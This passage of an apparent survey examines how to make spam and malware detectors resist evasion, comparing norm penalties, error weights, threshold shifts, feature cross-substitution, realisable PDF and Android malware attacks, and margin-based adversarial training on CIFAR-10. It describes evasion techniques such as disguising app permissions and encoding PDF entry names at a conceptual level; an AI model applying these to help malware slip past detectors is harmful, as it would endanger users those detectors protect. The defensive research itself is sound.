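Russu therefore also describes an "octagonal" penalty, which mixes the two:

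(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

Raising ρ from 0 towards 1 makes the weights more even but leaves fewer of them at zero. The test compared this penalty with the L1, L2 and L∞ penalties and with the elastic net, a mixture of L1 and squared L2. It covered spam detection and PDF malware detection, with 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples for each. The PDF detector used the 100 features with the highest values in malicious files, to make it harder for the evader to imitate legitimate files. In the table, evenness is ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), where d is the number of features. It reaches 100% when all the weights are the same size.

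| Penalty | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| L2 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| L1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |

The L∞ detector was the hardest to evade on both tasks. Biggio and colleagues had found that changing the strength of an L2 penalty did not make a PDF detector harder to evade, so the choice of norm matters more here than the amount of penalty. The octagonal detector was somewhat easier to evade than the L∞ detector, but it dropped 69 of its 100 PDF features. On spam it dropped only 12% of features, because the experimenters had tuned it to favour even weights more for that task.

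The octagonal PDF detector was harder to evade than the L2 detector even though its weights were less even, so evenness is an imperfect guide to robustness. Russu attributes this result to the attack, which could only increase feature values. Such an attacker can lower the score only through features with negative weights, so large positive weights do not make evasion easier. The penalty that exactly matches this attack would limit the size of the most negative weight and ignore the positive ones.

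### Why another group recommends the opposite penalty

Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014), in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, also studied spammers who change only a few features so that the message still works as spam. They concluded that L1 penalties are the best defence, and a journal version, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018), repeats the recommendation. L1 penalties concentrate the weights, so this conflicts with the other group's advice for the same kind of attack, which is to spread the weights out.

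The two groups assume different attackers. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes the 2014 game as a repeated exchange in which the attacker alters the malicious examples and the classifier refits to the altered data, until nothing changes. Bao and colleagues say this attacker picks the features to modify at random, which they consider suboptimal for someone who knows the detector. Russu's attacker knows the weights and modifies the features with the largest ones.

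That difference reverses the advice. Suppose an attacker changes k of the d features, each by one unit in the direction that lowers the score. If the attacker picks the features at random, the average fall in the score is k‖w‖₁/d. This is proportional to the L1 norm of the weights, so an L1 penalty is the right one. In the two-feature example, with one feature changed by one unit, the falls are as follows.

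| Penalty | Weights | Feature chosen at random | Feature with the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| L2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| L1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All three detectors give the malicious input a score of 1 before the attack, so the drops in their scores are comparable. The L1 detector does best against the random attacker, because half of the changes affect a feature it does not use, but it does worst against the informed attacker.

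Refitting may also have favoured the L1 penalty, since a detector that trains on altered messages can drop the features that attackers have spoiled. No experiment has separated this effect from that of random selection. The recommendation is also worded more broadly than its evidence supports. Bao and colleagues report that, in the 2014 experiment, L1 detectors lost accuracy more gradually than L2 detectors as attacks grew stronger, but this does not show how either compares with an L∞ penalty. The L∞ penalty is better justified against evaders who can find out the weights, as Lowd and Meek's spammers partly did with test messages.

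Bao and colleagues defend L1 penalties for a different reason. Earlier studies had counted how many changes an evader needed and concluded that detectors with fewer features were easier to evade. Bao and colleagues argue that this is unfair to small detectors and that the count should be divided by the number of features in use. By their measure, removing features made linear detectors more robust but somewhat less accurate. But an evader's work depends on the absolute number of changes. Changing 2 of a detector's 5 features is a 40% change, while changing 20 of 100 is only a 20% change but takes ten times as much work. The relative measure is useful if the designer also runs a separate check for unusual inputs, because Bao and colleagues found that altered inputs differed more from genuine ones, statistically, when the detector used fewer features.

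### Heavier weights on missed attacks

The norm controls how far an attack can lower the score, but it treats both classes alike. In *Robust Cost Sensitive Support Vector Machine*, Katsumata and Takeda (2015) allowed the set of possible disturbances to differ in size for each training input. They showed that such robust problems can be rewritten as penalised training in which the penalty for each input depends on its loss. They applied this to data with far more examples of one class than the other, and Russu applied the idea to evasion. Since evaders alter only malicious inputs, the designer should allow for larger disturbances to those inputs, and can do so by weighting errors on the two classes differently in the training loss.

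In the four-point example, doubling the weight on malicious inputs changes the objective to

Σ over benign i of max(0, 1 + f(xᵢ)) + 2·Σ over malicious i of max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + λ|w|

With λ = 4, the minimum is at w = b = 1/2. The benign input at −1 has a hinge loss of 1 and the other three inputs have none, so the total is 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3. The threshold is at −1, so an evader who starts at +1 would have to move by 2, which exceeds the budget of 1.5, and neither evader passes. The benign input at −1 scores exactly zero, so the detector does not flag it, but any benign input slightly above −1 would cause a false alarm.

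With λ = 1, the doubled weight has no effect. The minimum stays at w = 1 and b = 0 because every hinge loss there is zero, so the evader at +1 still passes.

| Penalty strength | Threshold with equal weights | Threshold with double weight on malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| λ between 0 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| λ between 2 and 6 | 0 | −1 |

Error weights therefore shift the threshold only when a strong penalty or overlapping classes already leave some training loss. They are also hard to tune for a particular attack budget. At λ = 4 the threshold stays at 0 until the malicious weight reaches 1.5, then jumps to −1 and stays there however large the weight becomes. The jump would be less abrupt with more data, but the designer would still have to find the right weight by experiment.

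Russu and colleagues list unequal error weights, alongside the choice of penalty, as a way to drastically improve the security of linear detectors. In the digit and spam tests in Russu's thesis, however, most of the improvement came from the norm, and unequal error weights added only a little. Fixing the false-alarm rate at 1% probably explains much of this. If unequal error weights lower the threshold and so catch more attacks, holding false alarms at 1% means raising it again. Unequal error weights can then help only by improving how the detector weighs its features.

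For kernel detectors, it is unclear which class should get the heavier weight. Russu derives a bound on the fall in the score that suggests a lower weight for malicious inputs, because this limits their influence on the score. The bound also suggests matching the kernel to the attack, with the Gaussian kernel for dense attacks and the Laplacian kernel, e^(−γ‖x − x′‖₁), for sparse ones. However, the bound is not a reliable guarantee, because its derivation works only if every training input raises the score of nearby inputs, and benign inputs lower it. Russu cautions that general conclusions are difficult and that the weights depend on the data. In a test on 5,000 malicious and legitimate PDF files, Laplacian detectors with unequal weights did better against sparse attacks than those with equal weights. The test did not include a Gaussian kernel, so it did not check the advice about matching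 the kernel to the attack.

### Lowering the threshold

A designer who knows the evaders' budget can change the threshold directly. An evader with budget B can lower a linear score by B‖w‖*, whatever the starting point. If the detector flags inputs with scores above −B‖w‖* instead of above 0, the evader passes only when

f(x) − B‖w‖* ≤ −B‖w‖*, which means f(x) ≤ 0

The designer adds B‖w‖* to b and does not retrain. The detector then catches exactly those attacks that the original detector would have caught if nobody had altered them. But every benign input with an original score above −B‖w‖* and at most 0 becomes a false alarm.

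With w = 1, b = 0 and B = 1.5, the full shift moves the threshold to −1.5. Both evaders fail, but the detector also flags the benign input at −1. A smaller shift is enough here, because the lowest-scoring malicious input has a score of 1 rather than just above zero. A threshold at −0.75 stops both evaders and causes no false alarm. Changing b alone to 0.75 sets this threshold, and the resulting detector makes the same decision on every possible input as the one produced by the more elaborate training against the evaders' movements, which has w = 4 and b = 3.

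This holds more generally for separable data, and it is the strongest argument for regularisation. A linear detector needs a gap of more than B‖w‖* between the lowest malicious score and the highest benign one to catch every malicious training input moved by up to B without a false alarm on the training data. The best detector therefore has the largest gap relative to ‖w‖*, and a weak penalty in the matching norm selects it, with a gap of 2. With the right threshold, this detector can withstand any budget below 2/‖w‖*, and no other linear detector can withstand a larger one. The limit is 2 for the four points. In the two-feature example, against evaders limited in the L1 norm, it is 6 with the L∞ penalty, 5 with the L2 penalty and 4 with the L1 penalty.

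When the classes overlap, the designer has to accept either missed attacks or false alarms. Suppose benign and malicious scores are normally distributed with means of −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and evaders can lower their scores by B‖w‖* = 1.

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | False alarms | Attacks caught, unaltered | Attacks caught, after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
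| Halfway between the classes | 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Lowered by B‖w‖* | −1 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| False alarms held at 1% | 0.33 | 1% | 95.3% | 75.0% |

Lowering the threshold restores the original detection rate of 97.7%, but the filter then blocks about 1,590 of every 10,000 legitimate messages instead of 230, which few mail providers could accept. If the false-alarm rate is fixed at 1%, the benign scores determine the threshold, so the designer cannot lower it. The designer can then reduce the damage only by finding weights that separate the classes better relative to ‖w‖*, and the norm used in the penalty matters for finding them.

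### Which norm suits adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered by an attack, already includes the attack in the loss, so one might expect the norm of any extra penalty to matter less. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, found that it matters more as attacks grow. They studied linear classifiers that minimise

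Σ over i of the worst-case loss on input i, when it can move by up to ε, + λ·r(w)

where r is a penalty of some chosen norm. The inputs were Gaussian and a hidden linear rule, possibly with noise, set the labels. They let the numbers of training examples and features both grow without limit at a fixed ratio, which allowed them to calculate the error on new data exactly. Simulations with 1,000 features served as a check.

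The error under attack can be split into ordinary errors and boundary errors, which are inputs the classifier gets right until someone moves them. For L∞ attacks, an L1 penalty did better than an L2 penalty when the attacks were large and there were few training examples relative to the number of features. Of the penalties compared, only L1 brought the boundary error towards zero as examples became very scarce. When some directions were easier to disturb than others, the penalty in the dual norm again gave the lowest error under attack, and its advantage grew with ε.

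However, the matching norm was not always the best. Without an attack, an L2 penalty suits Gaussian data. With one example per feature, the best penalty moved smoothly from L2 to L1 as ε increased, taking the form Σ|wⱼ|^r with r between 1 and 2 for attacks of intermediate size. The choice of penalty therefore has to account for both fitting the data well and limiting the attack, and the second dominates only when attacks are strong. In the separable example above, the matching norm was best for every budget because that calculation considered only the training inputs.

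This analysis supports choosing the norm to fit the attack, but it does not settle the dispute over sparse attacks, because its results for standard norms exclude attacks limited in the L1 norm, which are the ones that call for an L∞ penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues also let the attacker alter examples from both classes and used classifiers without a bias term, so their results do not show where to put the threshold against evaders.

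### What the designer has to know

Choosing the norm requires knowing whether evaders will make a few large changes or many small ones, and whether they can learn the weights. A wrong guess can leave the detector easier to evade than no guess would. On the digits, switching from L2 to L∞ helped against sparse attacks but made dense ones more effective. The octagonal penalty doesn't protect against this mistake, because it is a compromise between sparsity and security against sparse attacks. In a dense attack on another image of a 9, the octagonal and L∞ detectors both failed, while the L2 and elastic net detectors did not.

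To choose the threshold, the designer must estimate B in the units of the features. If the estimate is too high, the detector blocks legitimate messages for no benefit, and if it is too low, some evaders pass. The designer can choose error weights without an explicit estimate of B, but still needs simulated attacks of about the right size, as in Russu's experiments.

All three adjustments also assume that one norm describes what evaders can do. The designer can relax this assumption a little by giving features different costs. If changing feature j by one unit costs aⱼ, as in Lowd and Meek's model, the matching penalty is the largest value of |wⱼ|/aⱼ, which allows large weights on features that are costly to change. The designer must then estimate every aⱼ, and the costs must add up across features, so changing one word can't affect the cost of changing another.

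## When distance between features misstates the attacker's cost

Every norm penalty implies an amount of effort for each change an attacker might make. Even if that amount varies by feature, the effort for separate changes adds up. But real evaders can often make two changes with less effort than one, and they cannot make some changes at all.

### A synonym and a script

Suppose a spam filter has one feature for the word "money" and another for "cash". A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" changes two features, so the L1 distance is 2. Deleting "money" changes only one. Deletion is therefore the smaller change by this measure, even though it removes part of the sales pitch and the synonym keeps it. Giving each word its own weight doesn't solve the problem. High weights on both words increase the distance for deletion, but they increase it even more for replacement.

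A further difficulty with malware is that some changes stop it from working. A detector of malicious PDF files might use two features. The first is 1 if the file contains JavaScript (code that runs when someone opens the file), and the second is 1 if the author's name is missing. The malicious training files are at (1, 1) and the benign ones at (0, 0). The attack needs the JavaScript, so the attacker has to keep it, but anyone can add an author's name in seconds. Removing the JavaScript and adding a name each move the file an L1 distance of 1.

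A weak L∞ penalty, which matches this distance, gives w = (1, 1) and b = −1. The table compares this detector with a version that has a lower threshold and with one that uses only the JavaScript feature.

| Detector | Attack with an author's name added | Benign file with no author's name |
|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 1), b = −1 | passes, score 0 | passes, score 0 |
| w = (1, 1), b = 0 | flagged, score 1 | flagged, score 1 |
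| w = (2, 0), b = −1 | flagged, score 1 | passes, score −1 |

Only the last detector classifies both files correctly, and no attack that needs JavaScript can evade it. The L∞ penalty rules out this detector because its largest weight is 2 instead of 1. A designer who knew that the attacker had to keep the JavaScript could set an unlimited cost for that feature, and the matching penalty would then ignore its weight. Setting a separate cost for each feature can describe a feature that the attacker must keep, but not a synonym, because the cost of removing one word depends on whether the other replaces it.

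A wrong cost is a different mistake from a wrong objective. A designer might correctly assume that the attacker only wants to evade detection, and might then minimise the adversarial risk with the benign files left unchanged. If the assumed cost is still the L1 distance with a budget of 1, the modelled attacker can evade the JavaScript detector by deleting the JavaScript, so the designer has no reason to prefer that detector. The designer would choose it if the modelled attacker instead maximised the loss but could make only changes that kept the attack working.

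### Feature cross-substitution

Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), proposed a cost function that allows for synonyms. They assign each feature i a class Fᵢ of features that can serve the same purpose, such as words with the same meaning or spellings that differ by a few letters. The cost of changing x into x′ is

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min over j in Fᵢ with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ of aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|

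where a term counts as zero if nothing in its class has changed. When "cash" replaces "money", the new value of "cash" equals the old value of "money" and the other way round, so both terms are zero and the replacement is free. Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs aᵢ, and so does adding "cash" while keeping "money".

In simulated attacks on filters for the Enron emails, evasion had a significantly lower cost under this cost function than under the usual distance, and the difference grew with the number of substitutes in each class. An evader with a fixed budget can therefore evade the filter more often than we would expect from the usual distance. Attackers can also make substitutions outside spam. For example, a malicious script can copy a file with either of the Unix commands "cp" and "cat".

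Substitution is easiest when the detector ignores the substitute. Designers often remove features that add little to accuracy, either directly or with a sparse penalty. For example, suppose the training set has ten legitimate messages that contain neither word, nine spam messages with "money" and one with "cash". Training minimises the summed hinge loss plus λ times a norm of the weights. For any λ between 1 and 9, an L1 penalty gives w = (2, 0) and b = −1, because a weight on "cash" would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the loss. The other nine spammers can then pass by switching to "cash". With the same λ, an L∞ penalty gives w = (2, 2) and b = −1, because an equal weight on "cash" adds nothing to the penalty. Switching words then leaves the score at 1. However, no norm gives a useful weight to a misspelling that never occurs in the training messages.

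Li and Vorobeychik tested how removing features affected detectors trained on the Enron emails, spam from the linguistics mailing list and a set of internet advertisements. They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes and kept the highest-ranked ones, from 5 to 1,000 on the Enron data. They trained naive Bayes, linear and Gaussian-kernel support vector machines, and neural networks on these features. When an evader attacked the detectors, the lowest error tended to require more features than it did without an attack. Evasion could account for most of the test error when much of the traffic was malicious. Li and Vorobeychik told reviewers that in many cases it added several times as much error as all other causes.

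In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, one reviewer could not see the shift towards more features in most of the plots and asked whether the trade-off existed at all. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the error curves were flat over a wide range, so they had taken the smallest number of features that reached the minimum, and that they did not claim the effect was universal. But if a curve is flat, a designer could keep more features than this rule selects without losing accuracy. The experiment is better evidence that small feature sets can be risky than that attacks always change the optimal number of features.

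Another reviewer thought that, for the same budget, free substitution did not harm the detectors much more than the ordinary distance did. The reply was that the main experiments allowed replacements of only one or two letters, and that larger classes had a much larger effect. The difference was usually greatest at a budget of 5, because a much smaller budget did not allow an effective attack under either cost function and a much larger one allowed it under both.

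These experiments removed features before training and did not vary a sparse penalty. Li and Vorobeychik provide more direct evidence. They trained detectors to minimise the adversarial risk plus an L1 penalty. As they allowed the evader more test messages, fewer features had a weight of zero, even though the penalty favours zeros.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, found that the choice of features affects how well a filter resists evasion, even when the number of features stays the same. They trained linear spam filters on subsets of a 500-word dictionary. One method chose words for accuracy alone, and the other also favoured words that raised the average number of changes needed to evade the filter. Without an attack, the two methods did not differ significantly. When the attacker could change up to 20 words, the second method's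 filters always caught significantly more spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the study counted every changed word equally, so it did not treat synonym swaps as easier for the attacker.

One remedy is to replace each class of substitutes with a single feature, such as "contains money, cash or a variant of either". Swapping one substitute for another then leaves the score unchanged. On the Enron data, this often did significantly better than two existing game-based methods. It did relatively poorly on the mailing-list data, where an ordinary support vector machine already made few errors. A second remedy, training on the adversarial risk with the new cost function, did better than all the alternatives in every test. Both remedies need a list of substitutes in advance, and the list must exclude substitutions that would ruin the message.

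### Attacks on working PDF files

Security researchers distinguish attacks in feature space, which change the list of numbers that the detector receives, from attacks in problem space, which change the actual program or message. An attack is realisable if it produces a real file that still does its job. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes the obstacle between feature space and problem space as the inverse mapping problem. Extracting features from a program discards information, so there is no general way to turn an altered list of features back into a program, and a working program with those features may not exist.

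*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests whether defences designed in feature space protect against attacks on real files. It uses four detectors of malicious PDFs, all support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. SL2013 has 6,087 binary features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the file's internal structure. Hidost, a later version, merges similar paths into 961 features. PDFRate-R uses the numeric values of 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as its size and keyword counts. PDFRate-B uses the same features but records only whether each one is zero.

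The realisable attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing malware, to check that the file is still malicious. It uses the detector's scores to choose which variants to develop further.

The simulated attacker in feature space minimised the score plus a multiple of the L1 distance. This attacker is an explicit model of an evader, much like the trade-off model discussed earlier, whereas a loss-maximising attacker can also alter benign files. Tong and colleagues retrained each detector repeatedly on the evasions this attacker produced. For comparison, they retrained other detectors on files made by EvadeML. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

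| Detector | Original | Retrained in feature space | Retrained in feature space, conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Feature-space retraining helped the two structural detectors, but 38 of the 100 attacks still evaded one and 30 evaded the other. Retraining on EvadeML stopped nearly all of them, so good protection was possible. Strengthening the simulated attacker on SL2013 by lowering the cost of each change made the detector only slightly more robust and noticeably less accurate on unaltered files.

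The remaining failures came largely from changes that real attackers could not make. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would destroy the malicious behaviour. To find such features, they deleted the objects in each file one at a time and ran the result in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they tried replacing the object with one from a benign file. They listed a feature as conserved if both deletion and replacement destroyed the behaviour in enough files. The list had 8 features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. Most involved JavaScript or actions that run when the file opens.

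They then repeated the feature-space retraining, but didn't let the simulated evader change the conserved features. The evader's objective and the cost of all other changes stayed the same, yet robustness rose from 62% to 87% on SL2013 and from 70% to 100% on Hidost. The two-feature example suggests that this is because a simulated evader that can delete the JavaScript adds harmless feature lists to the training data with the label "malicious". The detector then has to rely less on JavaScript and flag more files that resemble benign ones. Consistent with this, holding the conserved features fixed also improved accuracy on unaltered files.

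An L1 penalty did poorly at finding the conserved features. Tong and colleagues trained linear detectors with a penalty strong enough to leave only as many features as there were conserved ones. The SL2013 detector kept 3 of its 8 conserved features, the Hidost detector 3 of 7 and the PDFRate-B detector 1 of 4. Keeping all the conserved features required a penalty weak enough to leave 510, 154 and 83 features respectively. The sparse SL2013 detector was also easy to evade. An L1 penalty favours features that separate the classes in the training data, and some of those reflect only carelessness, such as leaving out the author's name.

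Relying on conserved features alone did not give a practical detector either. EvadeML never evaded a detector that used only the 8 conserved features for SL2013, but that detector missed 11% of unaltered malware at a false-alarm rate of 4%. The conserved features were useful for limiting the simulated attacker while the detector kept using the other features as well. Choosing them by intuition was unreliable, since protecting only the JavaScript features gave 100% robustness on SL2013, better than the full list, but only 53% on Hidost.

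### Where feature-space models worked

Retraining PDFRate-R with the ordinary feature-space model raised its robustness from 2% to 100%, slightly better than retraining on EvadeML itself, but reduced detection at very low false-alarm rates. PDFRate-B, which reduces each feature to zero or non-zero, stopped every EvadeML attack without retraining, possibly because adding more of something already in the file no longer changed the score. A designer may therefore gain more from changing how features are measured than from using a more elaborate attack model.

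Feature-space retraining also did better against attacks that the designer had not prepared for. Tong and colleagues tried Reverse Mimicry, which inserts malicious code into benign PDFs instead of disguising malicious ones. SL2013 caught 25% of these files after retraining on EvadeML, 69% after ordinary feature-space retraining and 89% with conserved features fixed. The figures for Hidost were 28%, 47% and 97%. Against another attack, which adds benign features to malware, most detectors retrained on EvadeML caught nothing, while those with conserved features fixed caught everything. (This attack altered only the feature lists, though the additions would be easy to make in a real file.)

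An attack can even hide the conserved features. Tong and colleagues wrote the names of PDF entries in a numerical code that PDFRate's feature extractor could not read. A detector using only conserved features then caught none of the files. The full PDFRate-B detector, retrained with those features fixed, still caught 98%. The list of conserved features was no longer accurate for this attack, but the detector had also learned to use other evidence. An approximate cost can thus protect against more kinds of attack than an exact copy of one attack, if its errors are not too large.

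Li and Vorobeychik (2018) reported that training against an explicit evader was robust to errors in the model of the attacker. The results for SL2013 and Hidost show that this does not hold for every kind of error. Both detectors remained vulnerable to evasion after retraining against an evader with an inaccurate cost, even though the evader's modelled aim was close to the real attacker's.

### Android malware

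Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, made a similar comparison for Android apps. They attacked Drebin, a linear detector that records which permissions, commands and other components an app contains. They also attacked a neural network that uses the same features, and MaMaDroid, which measures how often one part of an app's code calls another.

They retrained each detector against two attackers in feature space. The greedy attacker minimised the score plus a multiple of the squared distance, and the random attacker changed features at random until the detector made a mistake. The table shows what percentage of 100 attacks on real apps each detector caught.

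| Detector and realisable attack | Original | Retrained, greedy attacker | Retrained, random attacker | Retrained on the same realisable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, encoded commands | 65% | 80% | 69% | 90% |
| Drebin, encrypted text | 80% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| Drebin, disguised permissions | 42% | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Neural network, encoded commands | 77% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Neural network, encrypted text | 84% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
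| Neural network, disguised permissions | 61% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid, rearranged code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Distance in feature space can overstate the attacker's effort, as it does when the attacker disguises an app's permissions. Android apps list the permissions they need in a file called the manifest. The attacker replaces the usual label for each request with a variant that Drebin does not read. Each hidden permission adds to the distance, but the attacker can hide them all with a single search and replace. Drebin also gives permissions large weights, so this easy edit lowers the score considerably. Retraining the neural network against the greedy attacker reduced the share of attacks it caught from 61% to 50%.

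Encrypting text in the code often did not affect any feature that Drebin uses, so the original detectors already caught most of the altered apps and feature-space retraining made little difference. Even retraining on the actual attack did not improve the neural network.

The largest gap was on MaMaDroid, where the attack moved pieces of code to other parts of the app. This shifts values from one feature to another in a pattern that neither simulated attacker reproduced. The cost function may not have been the only cause, because the greedy attacker could change these features only in fixed steps of 0.01 and may have searched badly. The detectors in the last column of the table have an advantage throughout, since they were trained on the same attack they then faced. Differences of two or three points represent only two or three apps.

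Training on one realisable attack sometimes helped against another. After retraining on encoded commands, Drebin caught 75% of the apps with disguised permissions, more than after either kind of feature-space retraining. But the same retraining made the neural network 7 points worse at catching these apps. Berger and colleagues did not try fixing conserved features, so their results don't show whether that would have closed the gap as it did for PDFs.

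### Modelling the changes themselves

Some recent work replaces distance with a description of what the attacker can do to a program. *REPLICANT* starts from a set of transformations of real code, each with a known effect on the features, and trains a policy to choose among them. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that monitor a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It measures the attacker's cost as the number of extra calls needed to evade the detector. This is still a count, but only of additions, so the attacker gains nothing by deleting calls that the malware needs.

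If attackers can only add content, the designer doesn't need to estimate their budget. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) bases its defence on monotonicity, which means the score never falls when a feature increases. For a linear detector, this requires every weight to be zero or positive. If each feature records something present in the file, adding any amount of content cannot lower the score. But the designer has to give up all evidence that a file is benign. For instance, a monotone detector cannot give a negative weight to the presence of an author's name, because any attacker could add one. EvadeML can also delete and swap objects, so monotonicity rules out only some of its attacks.

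## When maximising the training loss misses a successful evasion

A simulated attacker with the right costs and budget can still miss a change that would have evaded the detector. If the detector has two classes, an attacker who maximises the training loss finds an evasion whenever one exists within the individual budget. With three or more classes, the change that raises the loss most can leave the decision correct, even though another change of the same size would have altered it.

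### Two classes

The hinge and logistic losses depend only on the margin y·f(x) and never increase as the margin grows. For such losses, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, use the identity

max over x′ of loss(y·f(x′)) = loss(min over x′ of y·f(x′))

where x′ can be any input within the budget. The loss is therefore highest where the margin is lowest. As the earlier comparison of the two attackers noted, an evasion is within reach exactly when this lowest margin is zero or less, so a loss maximiser who finds the true maximum gets past too. The hinge loss is flat for margins above 1, but this matters only when every reachable input has a margin of at least 1, and then there is no evasion to find.

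### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes computes a score for each one and chooses the class with the highest. Training usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. The classifier is wrong when any other class has a higher probability than the true class, but the loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

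Suppose an attacker on a ten-class classifier can reach two altered inputs, A and B:

| Altered input | True class | Strongest rival | Each other class | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1.61 | correct |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | wrong |

The loss maximiser chooses A, which has twice the loss, and misses the successful attack at B. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) generalise this example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. With K classes, the decision can be correct when the true class has a probability just above 1/K, and wrong when that probability is just below 1/2. A loss between log 2 and log K can therefore accompany either a correct or a wrong decision. This range is empty for two classes, runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten, and extends to 6.91 for 1,000.

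Robey and colleagues also give the example of a linear classifier with three classes, whose scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class, and the attacker can move it up to a Euclidean distance of 0.8.

| Attacker's aim | Altered input | Scores | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | correct |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | correct |
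| Third class above the first | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | wrong |

The loss maximiser lowers the true class's score as fast as possible, which helps both rivals equally. An attacker who wants an error can lower it a little less and use the rest of the movement to raise one rival. The shortest movement that changes the decision has length 1/√2, or about 0.71. For any budget below 1, however, the loss maximiser moves straight up and the decision stays correct. Someone relying on this attack would wrongly conclude that the input is safe at budgets between 0.71 and 1. A better search for the maximum loss would not help, because this attack already finds the exact maximum.

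### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same bound for both attacker and defender. If a model misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy, measured in base-2 logarithms, is at least 1. This makes cross-entropy an upper bound on the zero-one loss. A defender can limit errors by making this bound small, but an attacker may make it large without causing any. The attacker needs a lower bound on the error, or an exact equivalent of it. The two sides should therefore optimise different quantities, so training is no longer a zero-sum game.

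For the attacker, Robey and colleagues use the negative margin. For each rival class j it is

Mⱼ(x) = score of class j − score of the true class

The classifier makes an error when the negative margin Mⱼ of some rival class is above zero. The attacker therefore looks for the movement and the rival that together give the largest Mⱼ. The movement succeeds if this maximum is positive, and no movement within the budget succeeds if it is negative. Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier, not just linear ones. In the three-class example, the largest Mⱼ is 0.13, so a successful attack exists, but the movement that maximises the loss misses it and leaves both rivals at −0.2.

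Their attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack", and their training method uses it in three steps:

1. For each rival class, take repeated gradient steps that raise its negative margin, returning to the allowed range after each step.
2. Keep the altered input for the rival with the largest negative margin.
3. Adjust the classifier's weights to lower the cross-entropy on that input, then continue with another training example.

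Robey and colleagues conclude that training on loss-maximising attacks "does not guarantee any improvement in robustness". This is too strong if it means that the worst-case loss gives no information about errors. If the attacker finds the true maximum, the worst-case cross-entropy in base 2 is an upper bound on the error, as is the worst-case hinge loss, even when that maximum occurs at an input that the classifier gets right. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy bound is 1.40, and the BETA objective gives a tighter bound of 1.33. The criticism is more serious when researchers use a loss-maximising attack to measure robustness, because they then count only the errors that the attack happens to find.

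A two-class detector has only one rival class, so BETA looks for the lowest margin, as a loss maximiser does. BETA could help with a classifier that separates several kinds of malware as well as benign files, but then an error is not always an evasion. Suppose the three classes in the example are spyware, benign and ransomware. For a spyware file, BETA can reach the same negative margin with either rival, so it may select the change that makes the file look like ransomware, which the scanner would still block. To model an evader, the designer should search only for changes that raise the benign score above every malicious one.

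### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, in several ways. One was standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the cross-entropy in small steps while staying within that limit.

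They were particularly interested in robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then falls. For each method they therefore tested two saved versions of the network, the one that did best on separate validation images and the one from the end of training. The table gives the percentage of test images that the best and last versions classified correctly. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

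| Training method | No attack, best / last | 10-step PGD, best / last | 10-step BETA, best / last | APGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 81.96 / 75.43 | 42.64 / 1.49 | 40.30 / 0.04 | 41.56 / 0.00 |
| 10-step PGD | 83.71 / 83.21 | 46.74 / 39.90 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| 10-step BETA | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.67 / 45.39 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
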